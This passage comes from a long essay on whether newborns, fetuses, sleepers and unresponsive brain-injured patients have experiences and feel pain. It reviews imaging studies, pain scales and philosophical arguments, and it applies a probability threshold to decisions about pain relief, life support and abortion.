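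The babies seemed more sensitive than the adults. At a force of 128 millinewtons, about the weight of 13 grams, 14% of the babies' brain volume became active, compared with less than 1% of the adults'. Goksan and colleagues concluded that the babies' experience was probably similar to what adults describe.

That goes further than the evidence. *From the Pain Matrix to Functional Networks* points out that many of these regions are also active when adults notice something striking but painless. A baby's brain might respond in the same places because the touch was sudden.

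Duff, Moultrie and colleagues (2020), in *Inferring pain experience in infants using quantitative whole-brain functional MRI signatures*, partly answered this objection. They looked for a pattern of brain activity that predicts how much pain adults report and does not appear when adults feel harmless stimuli or watch someone else in pain. The pattern appeared in both groups of newborns, 37 babies in all. A second pattern, which in adults reflects expectation, context and a sense of control, appeared only in the adults.

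This is better evidence than a list of active regions, but the pattern was validated in adults who could say how much something hurt. In a newborn it might track the incoming signals whether or not she feels them. The researchers also used only mild stimuli, which did not upset the babies, so we can learn little about surgery from the results. Brain activity and behaviour don't always match, either. Goksan and colleagues cite a trial in which sugar solution, commonly given to babies having blood tests, lowered their pain scores without reducing their brains' response to the needle. Either the sugar calmed babies who were still in pain, or the brain response was a poor measure of what they felt.

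In *Differential maturation of the brain networks*, Jones, Batalle and colleagues (2025) compared scans of 372 babies, aged between 26 and 42 weeks from the mother's last period, with scans of 98 adults to find out when the connections between such regions form. The network that registers a pain's location and strength reached adult levels at 34–36 weeks, and the network for its unpleasantness at 36–38 weeks. The network for evaluating pain, which relies on the prefrontal cortex, was still incomplete at full term.

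Jones and colleagues infer that preterm babies can register a harmful stimulus but are less able to find it unpleasant, and cannot consciously appraise it. The babies were scanned while asleep and without a harmful stimulus, so the scans show which connections were available, not what happens during an injury. Only 16 of the babies were under 34 weeks. The researchers also suggest that newborns may not be conscious of a harmful stimulus, because the prefrontal cortex is weakly connected. This suggestion depends on the disputed claim that experience needs the front of the brain. If that claim is false, the findings are consistent with newborns feeling pain without being able to think about it.

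### The dispute over fetal pain

Dominsky and Solt (2026), in *Fetal Pain*, describe an experiment from the 1990s that compared two ways doctors reach a fetus's blood. The needle can go into a vein inside the fetus's abdomen or into the umbilical cord where it joins the placenta, which has no nerves. Stress hormones rose within minutes when the needle entered the abdomen but not when it entered the cord. Fentanyl given directly to the fetus reduced the response. Fetuses therefore respond to harmful stimuli from about 18–20 weeks, but as with newborns, a hormonal response is weak evidence of pain.

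People who think pain requires the cortex say it begins much later. In an influential 2005 review, Lee and colleagues chose 29–30 weeks, when they thought the connections between thalamus and cortex begin to work, although the fibres start to enter the cortex at about 24 weeks. Others reply that the thalamus and the subplate beneath the cortex are active by about 20 weeks and might support a simple form of pain. Dominsky and Solt rightly object that even if pain does not need a mature cortex, the thalamus and subplate are not necessarily enough.

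In 2010, Britain's Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists held that a fetus could not feel pain before 24 weeks because its cortex was not connected, and that chemicals in the womb kept it in a sleep-like state even after that. The college's 2022 review no longer relies on the sedation argument and concludes that pain is unlikely before 28 weeks. The American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists says a fetus cannot feel pain until at least 24–25 weeks.

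According to slides on the neuroscientist Maria Fitzgerald's 2022 review, preterm babies before 33 weeks move and grimace in the same way whether someone lances their heel or touches it lightly. This is a good reason not to treat a grimace at that age as a sign of pain, but it is weaker evidence that the babies feel no pain, because they may feel a difference that their faces do not yet show.

Bellieni, Doheny and colleagues (2024) argue in *Fetal analgesia* that a fetus is a newborn who has not left the womb, and that the womb offers no special protection against pain. The comparison is strongest late in pregnancy, when doctors would routinely give pain relief to a preterm baby of the same age. It does not help with a fetus at 18 weeks, because no baby born that early survives.

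Surgeons can give a fetus opioids without first settling whether it can feel pain. The American Society for Maternal-Fetal Medicine considers conscious pain unlikely at the ages when many fetal operations take place, but it suggests opioids to limit the stress response and keep the fetus still. Dominsky and Solt warn that a muscle relaxant given alone only stops the fetus from moving, as it did in newborns.

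### Painful stimuli in unresponsive patients

For many years doctors assumed that patients in unresponsive wakefulness could not be in pain. *Can she hear me?* quotes a 1994 task force of American medical societies, which described such patients as "unaware and insensate". Researchers have since scanned patients' brains during painful stimulation.

*The Meaning of Pain in the Clinical Management of Patients With Disorders of Consciousness* (Contrada, Morone and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies of how these patients' brains respond to painful stimuli. A team led by Steven Laureys found that in unresponsive wakefulness a painful stimulus activated mainly the brainstem, the thalamus and the first cortical area to receive signals from the skin. In minimally conscious patients the response was broader and could include the insula and the anterior cingulate cortex, as in healthy people. Other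 researchers used brief laser pulses, which stimulate the nerve fibres for sharp pain, and recorded the response with EEG. In some unresponsive patients the response had much the same timing as in healthy people, while in others only the early part appeared.

Contrada and colleagues conclude that pain is more plausible in the minimally conscious state than in unresponsive wakefulness, because they think a person feels pain only when nociceptive signals reach large networks across the brain. Someone who holds the brainstem view would interpret the same scans differently, since the upper brainstem still responds in unresponsive wakefulness. Even on the cortical view, an individual patient may differ from the typical result for their diagnosis. Some patients diagnosed with unresponsive wakefulness are covertly aware, and there is no reason to think they are immune to pain.

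At the bedside, staff rely on scales that score what they can see.

| Scale | What staff score | Whom researchers tested |
|---|---|---|
| Critical-Care Pain Observation Tool | Face, movement, muscle tension, and how well the patient tolerates the ventilator | 105 heart-surgery patients, who also rated their own pain when conscious |
| Nociception Coma Scale–Revised | Face, movement and voice | 64 patients with disorders of consciousness |
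| Brain Injury Nociception Assessment Measure | Ten signs, including face, posture, pupils and heart rate | 157 patients with severe brain injuries |

Only the first of these has been checked against what patients said, and those patients did not have severe brain injuries. On the second, a cut-off score of 4 distinguished patients' reactions to hard pressure on a fingernail from their reactions to a tap on the shoulder. The scores also correlate with activity in the anterior cingulate cortex. In a study of 61 patients, scores were higher when staff used whatever seemed to hurt that patient, such as moving a stiff limb, instead of pressing a fingernail. A patient who barely reacts to the standard test may still react strongly during physiotherapy.

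Scores on the third scale rise during physiotherapy and fall after a dose of paracetamol. Its designers wanted it to work at any level of consciousness, so it measures nociception and cannot show whether the patient feels anything. All three scales can also miss pain in a patient who is aware but cannot move, because much of the score depends on movement. Heart rate and pupil size do not depend on moving the limbs, but drugs and the injury itself also affect them.

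Contrada and colleagues say that doctors often fail to assess or treat pain in these patients, which can have many causes, including fractures, pressure sores, catheters and permanently tightened muscles. They recommend removing the cause where possible, then giving a painkiller and comparing the patient's reactions before and after. If the patient stops grimacing, the drug has probably reduced nociception, though she might also stop because the drug has made her sleepy.

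The main drawback of treating pain that may not be there is sedation, which can hide the signs of awareness doctors look for and interfere with rehabilitation. Untreated pain can also hinder recovery, by making muscle stiffness worse and leaving a patient less able to take part in therapy. *Can she hear me?* argues that doctors should strongly consider pain relief for every patient with a disorder of consciousness, including those who fail tests of covert awareness, and review the decision as the patient's condition changes.

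## How rich the experience might be

A woman with an untreated fracture may be aware only of pain, while a man dozing on a beach may be aware of the sun, a conversation nearby, the smell of food and a vague thought about dinner. His experience is richer in most respects, but she needs attention because she is in pain.

Relatives ask about richness as well as pain. *Can she hear me?* mentions families who want to know whether a patient has a rich experience of her surroundings, and notes that clinicians have no professional guidance on how to answer. Part of the difficulty is that "rich" can refer to any of these:

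- how many things the person experiences at once
- how much detail those things have
- how much the experience changes over time
- how strongly the person feels good or bad
- whether the person is aware of herself, and of a past and a future

A state can be high in one respect and low in another, as three examples show. The entries are rough and describe typical cases.

| | Severe pain | Immersive dream | Bare presence in sleep |
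|---|---|---|---|
| Things experienced at once | Few | Many | None, or almost none |
| Detail | Often little beyond where it hurts | Uneven | None |
| Change over time | Little | A great deal | Little or none |
| Emotional intensity | Extreme | Often high | Low |
| Awareness of self and time | Mostly the present moment | A self in the scene, but seldom a correct idea of when or where | At most a sense of existing now |

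Severe pain is the clearest case, since a patient who experiences almost nothing else, like the one McKilliam imagines, may still be suffering badly.

Awareness of self and time can also be missing from an otherwise full experience. The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio distinguishes core awareness, a basic experience of the present, from extended awareness, which draws on memories of one's own life. According to *Typical and disrupted brain circuitry for conscious awareness*, nobody has established whether newborns have extended awareness. Henry Molaison had lost much of his, but a joke or a crossword may have occupied him as fully as it would anyone else.

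### Seeing more than one can report

In *Perceptual consciousness overflows cognitive access* (2011), the philosopher Ned Block argues that people experience more than they can report, or even think about, at the time. His main evidence is an experiment that George Sperling published in 1960. Sperling flashed 12 letters, in three rows of four, for a fraction of a second. People thought they had seen all or almost all of the letters but could name only three or four. In another version, a tone sounded just after the letters had vanished, and its pitch indicated which row to report. People could name three or four letters from whichever row they were asked for. They didn't know in advance which row that would be, so they must still have had information about three or four letters in every row, or roughly ten of the 12.

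Block infers that people experienced about ten letters clearly enough to tell them apart. Only three or four would fit into working memory, the short-term store that people use to think and speak. On his view, people could have reported any given letter, but not all of them.

His critics agree that the brain held the information, but they think it was unconscious until the tone drew attention to it. Before the tone, people may have experienced only a grid of letters, without experiencing which letters they were, or only scattered fragments of letters. Their impression of having seen every letter would then be an illusion, like that of a child who thinks the fridge light is always on because it is on whenever she opens the door. We find detail wherever we attend, so we assume we were experiencing it all along.

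Sid Kouider and his colleagues looked for such an illusion by putting rotated or flipped letters in the display. When these letters were in a row that people did not have to report, people sometimes remembered them as ordinary letters. Block replies that the team made the letters faint and followed them with a masking pattern, so people could name only about 1.5 letters per row and there was little rich experience to test. Even then, the illusion caused errors only 10–15% of the time.

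In *Perception and Iconic Memory*, Ian Phillips explains Sperling's result differently. What people experience at one moment may depend partly on what happens just afterwards, so the tone could affect which letters they experience. On this account, Sperling's volunteers may never have experienced ten specific letters at once.

People's scores fit all of these explanations, so Block relies heavily on what people say about their experience. In *Is the phenomenological overflow argument really supported by subjective reports?*, Cova, Gaillard and Kammerer investigated whether people describe it as he claims. They traced the claim to a few old sources and some informal remarks. They then reran Sperling's experiment and a similar one with rectangles, and asked participants about their experience in questionnaires and interviews. People's descriptions varied, and most did not support Block.

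This removes much of the support for Block's view but doesn't refute it, because people may be bad at describing something they saw for a fraction of a second. Adults do seem to overestimate how much they see. *The hierarchical sparse selection model of visual crowding* points out that we have the impression of rich detail across our whole field of view, yet often cannot identify an object off to one side when other objects surround it, an effect called *crowding*.

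The dispute affects what we can learn from tests on people who report nothing. Block cites experiments in which infants, like adults, can keep track of only a few objects at a time. His critics' view implies that a baby looking around a room experiences only a few definite things at any moment. If Block is right, she might experience far more of the room than she can remember or act on, and a patient who loses track of an instruction after two seconds could still be seeing and hearing a great deal.

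But Block's argument starts from people who could have reported any of the letters. It gives no reason to think someone has experiences if she cannot think about, remember or use anything her senses take in.

### What a baby's experience might be like

William James wrote in 1890 that a baby's world is a "blooming, buzzing confusion". He thought a baby receives sensations from all the senses at once and has yet to learn to separate them.

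On the website Edge, the psychologist Alison Gopnik says she believes, but cannot prove, that babies are more conscious than adults. She argues that adults stop noticing what they do expertly, such as walking home by the usual route, but become vividly aware when they fall in love or visit a new city. Babies are much better than adults at learning and much worse at screening things out, so she expects them to be vividly aware of far more of their surroundings. She adds that young children have many more connections between neurons than adults, and that some brain areas that adults use mainly for difficult new tasks are active in children even during ordinary ones.

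The comparison with travel is suggestive, but a new city is vivid partly because it differs from home, and a newborn has little to compare anything with. Rapid learning is also weak evidence of vivid experience, since sleeping three-month-olds can learn that a beep predicts a voice. Gopnik herself allows that babies may be more conscious in one way and less in another. They might be intensely aware of their surroundings without a constant sense of "I".

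Bayne, Frohlich and colleagues (2023), in *Consciousness in the cradle*, take a position between James and Gopnik. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science summarises it as the view that a baby's experience is coarser, slower and less differentiated than an adult's, but may be broader in some respects. In *New research sheds fresh light on the mystery of infant consciousness*, Joel Frohlich adds that babies are aware of fewer items at any one time, whereas Gopnik's picture suggests they are aware of more.

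The evidence that infants' experience is coarser than adults' is strong, at least for vision. In American Scientist (2016), the vision scientist Russell Hamer describes how researchers measure a baby's eyesight. They show her a grey screen with fine stripes on one side, and an adult who cannot see the stripes guesses from her behaviour which side they are on. If the adult guesses correctly more often than chance, the baby must have detected the stripes. Newborns can detect one or two pairs of stripes per degree of the visual field, three-month-olds about three, one-year-olds 12 and adults about 30. A thumb at arm's length covers about two degrees, so an adult could see some 60 pairs across it and a newborn two to four.

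Hamer concludes that a baby's visual world is organised, nothing like the confusion James described. A three-month-old in someone's arms can easily make out eyes, nose and mouth. His tests measure what babies can detect, so they set an upper limit on how detailed babies' visual experience could be, but they cannot show that babies experience all the detail they can detect.

Crowding makes a baby's vision coarser still. Farzin, Rivera and Whitney (2010), in *Spatial Resolution of Conscious Visual Perception in Infants*, showed babies aged 6 to 15 months pairs of faces away from the centre of their view, sometimes with other images beside them, and recorded where they looked first. The babies' effective resolution improved with age but was only half that of adults. Greenwood, Kyprianou and Dekker (2025), in *The development of visual acuity and crowding*, write that crowding usually leaves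 adults with a "gist", such as the main colour in an area, but without the fine detail. Babies may see only the gist of a larger part of a scene than adults do. This partly supports Gopnik's comparison of adult attention to a spotlight and a baby's to a lantern, but a baby who takes in more of a scene may also see each object in it less clearly.

Babies are slower as well. *Time Crawls*, by the same researchers, reports that 15-month-olds could tell alternating images apart only if each lasted about half a second, compared with about 50 milliseconds for adults. They easily noticed much faster flicker, so they could detect that something was changing but could not pick out the separate images. The gap between babies and adults is smaller on other tasks. *Peak alpha frequency is linked to visual temporal attention in 6-month-olds* (Arioli, Mattersberger and colleagues, 2024) cites research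 on how close together in time two images must be for people to merge them into one. The window is about 190 milliseconds between 6 and 12 months of age and about 70 by the age of five, the same as in adults.

The attentional blink is long in babies too. Leroy, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of the attentional blink in preverbal infants*, found that four-month-olds who had just seen a teddy bear missed a face to one side if it came 400 milliseconds after the bear. At 800 milliseconds they noticed the face only on the left, and they needed 1,200 milliseconds to notice it on the right. If a mother shakes a rattle and then quickly smiles, her baby may miss the smile. This doesn't mean that time seems to pass slowly for babies, since a film with fewer frames per second can last just as long.

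The claim that a baby's experience is broader than an adult's depends on differences that babies notice and adults miss. Young babies can tell apart speech sounds from languages they have never heard, an ability that Frohlich says they lose by about 10 months. They can also distinguish monkey faces that look alike to adults, though *Is Visual Perceptual Narrowing an Obligatory Developmental Process?* warns that recent findings cast doubt on how general this pattern is. In an experiment reported in *The Development of Binocular Suppression in Infants*, babies aged two to three months responded to masked faces that adults cannot see. The effect was small. An observer could locate the face from where the baby looked 57% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. By four to five months the effect was gone. The researchers suggest that the younger babies may perceive the separate images from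 their two eyes.

If so, a newborn's view might in one sense contain more than an adult's but be much harder to make sense of. But people with blindsight also respond to things they say they cannot see, so a baby might detect a difference without experiencing it.

In *A survey of views about infant consciousness*, 87% of respondents said that newborns have sensory experience, and the same percentage said they have emotional experience. Far fewer said that newborns experience themselves as acting (35%) or have conscious thoughts (24%), and about half thought that self-consciousness begins after six months. More respondents ticked "sensory" than said that newborns are conscious at all, so some must have been describing what newborns would experience if they were conscious, or using "sensory" to mean just detecting things.

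### A film in the scanner

Measuring richness directly from brain activity would be useful. Frohlich, in *When does the first spark of human consciousness ignite?*, writes that more complex activity generally goes with richer experience. But his team found that the complexity of babies' responses to sounds falls as they mature, and someone in agonising pain with nothing else in mind might not show complex activity. Another approach is to give an unresponsive patient something rich to experience and compare the patient's brain activity with that of people known to be experiencing it.

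Lorina Naci and her colleagues did this in 2014, as *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation* describes. Healthy people watched a short, suspenseful film in an fMRI scanner. Their brain activity rose and fell at the same moments, both in areas that process sights and sounds and in frontal and parietal areas that people use to plan and keep track of things. The researchers thought the frontal and parietal pattern came from following the plot and underlay the viewers' similar experiences.

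They then scanned two unresponsive patients during the film. One had not responded for 16 years, but his brain activity closely resembled that of the healthy viewers. A separate scan later identified him as covertly aware.

Unlike a test of command-following, the film provides evidence about what the patient was experiencing. To follow a story, a viewer has to recognise faces, objects and voices, remember what has happened and form some idea of what might happen next. If the patient's frontal and parietal activity came from following the story, his experience probably had many contents, changed from scene to scene and included some sense of time. *Indicators and criteria of consciousness* calls the study very promising because it is a step from detecting whether a patient is conscious towards decoding what he is conscious of.

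It is less certain that he felt the suspense. His brain activity could have matched that of healthy viewers because he was working out the plot, whether or not he cared how it ended. The method also detects only what viewers have in common, so it would miss his boredom, his memories or a pain in his shoulder. A mismatch would not show that a patient's experience was poor, either. A woman who can no longer see well or understand speech would fail to follow the film but might still enjoy her daughter's voice.

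A patient who can follow a plot may also be able to understand his own situation. *Can she hear me?* argues that suffering in these patients can include fear and despair as well as pain, and cites the philosopher Peter Wessel Zapffe, who thought that people cope with distressing thoughts mainly by distracting themselves. An unresponsive patient has few ways to distract himself. Scales that score grimaces and muscle tension are unlikely to detect this kind of suffering.

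### Immersive dreams and bare presence

People who look equally asleep can be having very different experiences. In an immersive dream, the sleeper feels present in a place, events follow one another, and emotions can be strong, as they were for the patient who searched for her baby during a parasomnia episode. But she may not have known that she was in bed or that her daughter was grown up.

At the other extreme, some of Michalak's volunteers reported bare presence. Frohlich discusses an even emptier state, the "contentless consciousness" described by the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, which lacks any sense of time or space. Frohlich speculates that if a fetus had any experience before 24 weeks, it might be of this kind. A sleeper who notices time passing has a slightly richer experience, though researchers might record both as "presence".

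Studies of how often sleepers have experiences count a nightmare and a faint sense of existing the same way. Reports are also less reliable about how rich a dream was than about whether there was one. Sleepers forget much of what they dreamed, and if Block is right, they may have experienced more than they could have described even at the time. But they also tend to fill gaps and tidy up the story after waking. Siclari's recordings gave some support to reports that a dream contained a face or speech, but they could not show how detailed the face was or what the voice said. A woman who says she dreamed of a crowded market probably dreamed of something like one, but she may have added most of the crowd after she woke.

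## Assuming experience until shown otherwise

Doctors, nurses and parents have to decide how to treat an unresponsive patient or a newborn before anyone can tell them whether that person is having experiences. Kate Bainbridge was 26 when an inflammation of the brain and spinal cord left her unresponsive for about five months, although she still slept and woke. Staff gave her a feeding tube and a breathing tube through the neck but explained neither, because they presumed she was unconscious. When she could communicate again, using a keyboard, she wrote, "I wondered why I did not eat," and described trying to hold her breath to escape the pain of having her mouth suctioned.

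Birch (2024), in *The Edge of Sentience*, concludes from her case that nobody should simply presume that a person feels nothing if that person might realistically feel something. But "assume she is conscious until shown otherwise" could be advice about what to believe, where research should start, or how to act. Someone who fastens a seat belt acts as if they might crash, without believing that they will. Researchers testing a drug usually start from the hypothesis that it does nothing, even if they expect it to work.

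The assumption is too crude to guide beliefs about all sleepers, coma patients and babies. It is reasonable to believe that a newborn who is awake and feeding probably has experiences, but not that every patient in a coma or every sleeper in the first hour of N3 probably does. A default can supply only a starting probability, which should be revised to fit the evidence for each person.

### Andrews on where research should start

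The philosopher Kristin Andrews defends assuming that all animals are conscious as a starting point for research. Most researchers look for markers of consciousness and ask which animals have them. In *All Animals are Conscious* (2022), Andrews objects that this method all but guarantees a positive answer for any animal studied, even a sponge. One reason, according to Faunalytics' *What If We Assumed That All Animals Are Conscious?*, is that researchers keep finding new markers but have none whose presence would count against consciousness.

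Andrews later applied the argument to *C. elegans*, a tiny worm. As she summarises it in *New paper in Mind & Language*, we must accept that the worms are conscious, reject the particular markers, or reject the whole method. She rejects the method. She thinks only a secure theory of consciousness could show which animals are conscious, and that researchers are more likely to reach one if they assume all animals are conscious and study how their consciousness differs.

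An example in Branding's *Can a marker approach exclude?* helps explain why Andrews thinks the assumption is needed. Someone who has studied only corkscrews may conclude that nothing without a screw can open a bottle of wine, until they see a pump push the cork out with air. A theory of consciousness based on humans could be wrong about snails in the same way. We can test the pump by trying it, but we seem to need a general theory to know whether snails are conscious, and to know whether they are conscious before we can build a general theory. Andrews avoids this circularity by assuming an answer.

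Bayne and colleagues (2024) object that few people would want to assume that all animals are conscious, including Placozoa, which are among the simplest animals known. Andrews treats this assumption as revisable, and in *New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness* she accepts that further study might show that some species are not conscious.

The argument applies only partly to humans. Sleepers can report after waking, some patients recover and describe what happened to them, and their brains are like those of people who can speak. Researchers therefore have less need to assume the answer, because they can test a theory on people close to the disputed cases. The assumption could even hinder research. Researchers could not have validated PCI if they had assumed that everyone under deep anaesthesia was having experiences.

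Newborns are more like Andrews's animals, because neither can report experiences and both have brains that differ from those of adult humans. Asking how a baby's experience might differ from an adult's has led to useful work on how much detail babies see and how fast they see it. That work is sound whether or not its designers assumed that babies have experiences, so it isn't evidence for that assumption.

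### Birch's precautions

Birch proposes that when a being is a *sentience candidate*, people are obliged to discuss which precautions would be in proportion to the risk. He uses "sentience" for the capacity to have experiences that feel good or bad. A being is a candidate if the evidence shows a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and is detailed enough for people to identify risks to the being's welfare and design precautions.

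He suggests that a panel of about 150 randomly chosen citizens hold this discussion, advised by experts. They would ask whether each proposed measure is compatible with our shared values, does enough about the risk, imposes no more harm or cost than necessary, and is consistent with how we treat other risks. He leaves the decision to citizens because how much risk to accept is a question of values, on which scientists have no special authority. A doctor at night who cannot convene a panel can still ask whether she could justify her decision to one.

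His own recommendations are proposals for such panels.

- **Unresponsive patients.** Staff should interpret any sign that would indicate pain in a conscious patient as a sign of pain, and treat it. In every important decision they should allow for a realistic possibility that the patient feels good or bad, without taking this as a reason to expect recovery. He would also stop using the categories "vegetative" and "minimally conscious" in treatment and law.
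- **Fetuses.** They become candidates at about 12 weeks, the earliest date for which he finds credible evidence. Doctors should consider anaesthesia and pain relief in any surgery on a fetus, and hospitals should publish what they do.
- **Newborns.** He thinks the caution that doctors now show towards newborns in pain is right, and wants them to extend it to unresponsive patients.

Birch's case against the diagnostic categories rests partly on evidence that doctors misdiagnosed about 40% of the patients they classed as vegetative. *An Assessment of the Court's Role* warns that the older studies behind this figure did not concern vegetative states that doctors now class as permanent, which in Britain generally means at least a year after a traumatic brain injury. The figure may therefore not apply to the patients whose treatment courts most often consider. But Birch's argument does not depend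 on it, since even some correctly diagnosed patients are covertly aware. He accepts that the categories still help to predict recovery, which is a good reason to keep them for that purpose.

### Errors in both directions

A test can miss a patient who is aware, or wrongly identify an unaware patient as aware. In *Risk, diagnostic error, and the clinical science of consciousness* (2015), Peterson, Cruse, Owen and colleagues point out that the choice of statistical method in tests of covert command-following can lead to either error.

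Tests of whether patients can follow commands err in both directions. *Can she hear me?* describes an fMRI study in which a patient failed the test but later recovered and said that she had understood the task and tried to do it. Birch notes that, by a calculation in the supplement to Claassen's 2019 study, about five of the 104 patients would probably pass by chance, so perhaps five of the 16 who passed were not following commands.

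No statistical method removes this problem, since a stricter threshold produces fewer false alarms but more missed patients. Choosing a threshold means deciding which error is worse. Philosophers call the danger of error in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis *inductive risk*, an idea that Richard Rudner introduced in the 1950s. The bioethicist L. Syd M Johnson applies it to brain injury in the chapter *Inference and Inductive Risk*, and proposes that the more ethically serious a mistake would be, the less risk of it a doctor should take in drawing a conclusion. In *The Ethics of Uncertainty*, Johnson (2021) also wants to shift attention from whether patients still count as persons to these risks, respect for the patient's autonomy, and justice.

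The principle is sound, but it causes problems if doctors use it to decide what to call a patient. Suppose a doctor accepts weak evidence as enough to call a patient "aware", because untreated pain would be terrible. A colleague deciding about life support may then read "aware" in the notes, though the same evidence may be far too weak for that decision. *Patient values and inductive risk in disorders of consciousness* offers a better approach, in which the patient's values should not affect how doctors gather evidence of consciousness but should be the main influence on how they respond to it. The notes could then give a rough probability that the patient is aware, and doctors could set a different threshold for each decision. Fischer and Truog, in *The Problems With Fixating on Consciousness in Disorders of Consciousness*, likewise want doctors to rely less on the distinction between conscious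 and unconscious patients, because they think there is no sharp line between the two and that we cannot know whether many patients are conscious.

### A threshold for pain relief

A simple rule makes the idea of setting a threshold more precise. Let *p* be the probability that a patient has experience that needs protecting. Let *C* be the cost of protecting her needlessly, and *L* the cost of wrongly failing to protect her. If protection costs the same whether or not she has experience, then protecting her costs *C*, and not protecting her has an expected cost of *p* × *L*. She should have protection if

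*p* > *C* / *L*

Suppose that a painkiller's side effects do 1 unit of harm and that leaving a person in pain does 20. Giving the painkiller is then the better choice if the chance that the person is in pain is above 1/20, or 5%. A doctor who is 90% sure that a patient feels nothing should therefore still treat her.

Some kinds of protection have a downside only when they are unnecessary, and the threshold for using them is *C* / (*C* + *L*), which is 4.8% in this example. The two formulas differ more when *C* and *L* are similar. If both are 10, protection is never justified under the first formula but is justified above 50% under the second. The first formula fits pain relief better, because a painkiller causes drowsiness whether or not the patient was in pain. If the drug removed only half of the suffering, the first formula's threshold would double to 10%.

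The relevant probability is that the patient is in pain, which is lower than the probability that she has experience. In the large study of covert awareness described earlier, 20% of patients diagnosed with coma or unresponsive wakefulness responded to commands in brain recordings. Suppose a patient has a 20% chance of having experience and, if she does, a 60% chance that her grimace means pain. The chance that she is in pain is then 12%, well above the threshold. If she has no injury and shows no sign of distress, it might be only 1%. This supports Birch's rule of treating signs of pain, but not giving every unresponsive patient constant painkillers. A patient who cannot grimace still needs attention, because a fracture, a pressure sore or a planned operation is also evidence.

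Under this rule, the dispute over whether newborns are conscious matters little for pain relief. Even a specialist who denies that they are, but admits a 10% chance of being wrong, should want a baby to have an anaesthetic for surgery. People can misjudge *C* as well as *p*, as they did with infant surgery. Surgeons feared that anaesthetics were unsafe, but Birch points out that they should also have worried about operating on a baby during a massive stress response. In 1987 the American Academy of Pediatrics and the American Society of Anesthesiology recommended anaesthesia for newborns and described it as relatively safe.

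When a precaution takes almost no effort, even a very small chance that the patient is having experiences is enough to justify it. Explaining a feeding tube to Kate Bainbridge would have taken a minute. Staff should also tell unresponsive patients what they are about to do, and avoid discussing their chances of survival at the bedside.

Nobody can measure these costs precisely. Birch rejects any fixed threshold as arbitrary and says he is offering a procedure, not a decision rule. The formula's threshold varies with the costs, but he is right that the costs are value judgements. The formula is useful because it shows which disagreements affect the decision. For example, two doctors who put the probability of experience at 10% and 60% should make the same decision about paracetamol.

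### Life support

The rule does not transfer to life support, because it assumes that an aware patient would always want protection. Stopping treatment can end the life of a person who would have recovered or come to value the life she had. Continuing it can keep a person alive for years in a condition she had said she would not accept, possibly in pain or despair.

Whether evidence of awareness is a reason to keep a patient alive depends on what her life would be like for her. Suppose that continued life would be worth +20 to an aware patient if she values it, and −20 if she finds it unbearable. If there is a 30% chance that she values it, the expected value for an aware patient is 0.3 × 20 − 0.7 × 20 = −8. Raising the probability that she is aware from 10% to 90% changes the expected value of continuing from −0.8 to −7.2, so evidence of awareness is a reason to stop. If there is a 70% chance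 that she values her life, the same evidence is a reason to continue. This calculation leaves out the effects on her family and whatever her earlier wishes require even if she has no experience.

Awareness is also related to recovery, though less closely than families may hope. *Can she hear me?* reports that about 60% of covertly aware patients do not regain even partial independence, and 15–30% never visibly regain consciousness. Wang, Xue and Di (2026) stress in *From detection to decision* that whether a patient is conscious now and how well she will function later are separate questions.

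Birch argues that the law makes these decisions worse. Many patients need only food and water through a tube, and in Britain the lawful way to let them die is to stop the tube feeding. Death can then take two to three weeks. Some relatives told the researchers Celia and Jenny Kitzinger that the patient would never have wanted to live like this, but that they could not put her through such a death. Doctors can give sedatives and painkillers, but they may give too little because they fear prosecution if a large dose hastens death. If a patient might be aware, the assumption of experience matters most here, and it favours heavier sedation. Birch wants the law to protect doctors who provide it.

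He also thinks that families decide too early. In the first days after an injury, many patients need a ventilator and would die quickly if it were switched off. Families know they may not have this option later, so they feel pressure to take it. In a Canadian study of intensive care after brain injury, about 70% of deaths followed a decision to withdraw treatment, and around half of these happened within three days. A gloomy forecast can then be self-fulfilling, because the patient dies before anyone can see whether they would have recovered. Wang and colleagues suggest time-limited trials, in which doctors and family agree to continue treatment for a set period and then decide again. This is sensible where waiting is possible, since a decision to continue, unlike a death, can be reversed. But if the patient is suffering, waiting prolongs it.

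Treating a patient as possibly conscious may also raise false hope. Birch believes staff can manage this through clear communication, but that seems optimistic, because Wang and colleagues cite research in which relatives and clinicians reached very different conclusions about a patient's chances from the same evidence. Staff can at least avoid adding to false hope by saying that they are treating pain as a precaution and have seen no new sign of recovery. *Can she hear me?* notes that some relatives are distressed to think the patient may be suffering, while others find their time with her more meaningful.

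In *The Sources of Uncertainty in Disorders of Consciousness*, Johnson and Lazaridis (2018) argue that more accurate tests would not by themselves settle such decisions, and that some of the uncertainty may never go away. It is often easier to find out what the patient wanted than what she is experiencing.

### Fetuses and abortion law

Birch's date of 12 weeks draws heavily on the work of the neuroscientist Stuart Derbyshire. In the 1990s Derbyshire called "fetal pain" a misnomer and suggested that experience begins months after birth. But in 2020 he and John Bockmann argued that pain might be possible from about 12 weeks, because the cortex may not be necessary for it and fibres from the thalamus already reach the subplate beneath the cortex.

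In 2010, Britain's Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists ruled out fetal pain before 24 weeks, relying on what most neuroscientists believe. Birch rightly calls this a fallacy, because a majority can be wrong. But his own rule, that the line should follow the earliest scientifically credible estimate, lets the most extreme credible view set the date, however few people hold it. This does little harm if the date only starts a discussion, as he intends, but the date would be a poor guide to how likely a fetus is to feel pain at 12 weeks, for which the evidence is very weak.

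Fetal surgery is the easier case, since doctors have reasons to give the fetus pain relief whether or not it feels anything. Even so, a review that Birch cites found that fewer than half of published reports of fetal surgery mentioned trying to give the fetus pain relief directly.

Abortion is a harder case. In high-income countries, about 90% of abortions take place before 12 weeks, so the question concerns the rest. Birch thinks doctors should tell patients who ask that fetal pain is a "realistic possibility" after 12 weeks, and that the matter is very uncertain. The phrase could mislead patients, because on the scale that British government analysts use, which he reproduces, it means a probability of at least 40%. He thinks that bar is too high, but a patient cannot know which meaning her doctor has in mind. "Unlikely, but scientists cannot rule it out" would be clearer.

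Some people fear that accepting early experience would lead to stricter abortion laws. Birch replies that the issues are separate, because having feelings is not usually thought to be enough for a right to life. Most people accept that cows and pigs have feelings without granting them that right. He also cites Judith Jarvis Thomson's argument that even a person with a right to life has no automatic right to use someone else's body to survive. Frohlich thinks the evidence for fetal experience is limited almost entirely to the last three months of pregnancy, and agrees that this evidence should not restrict access to abortion.

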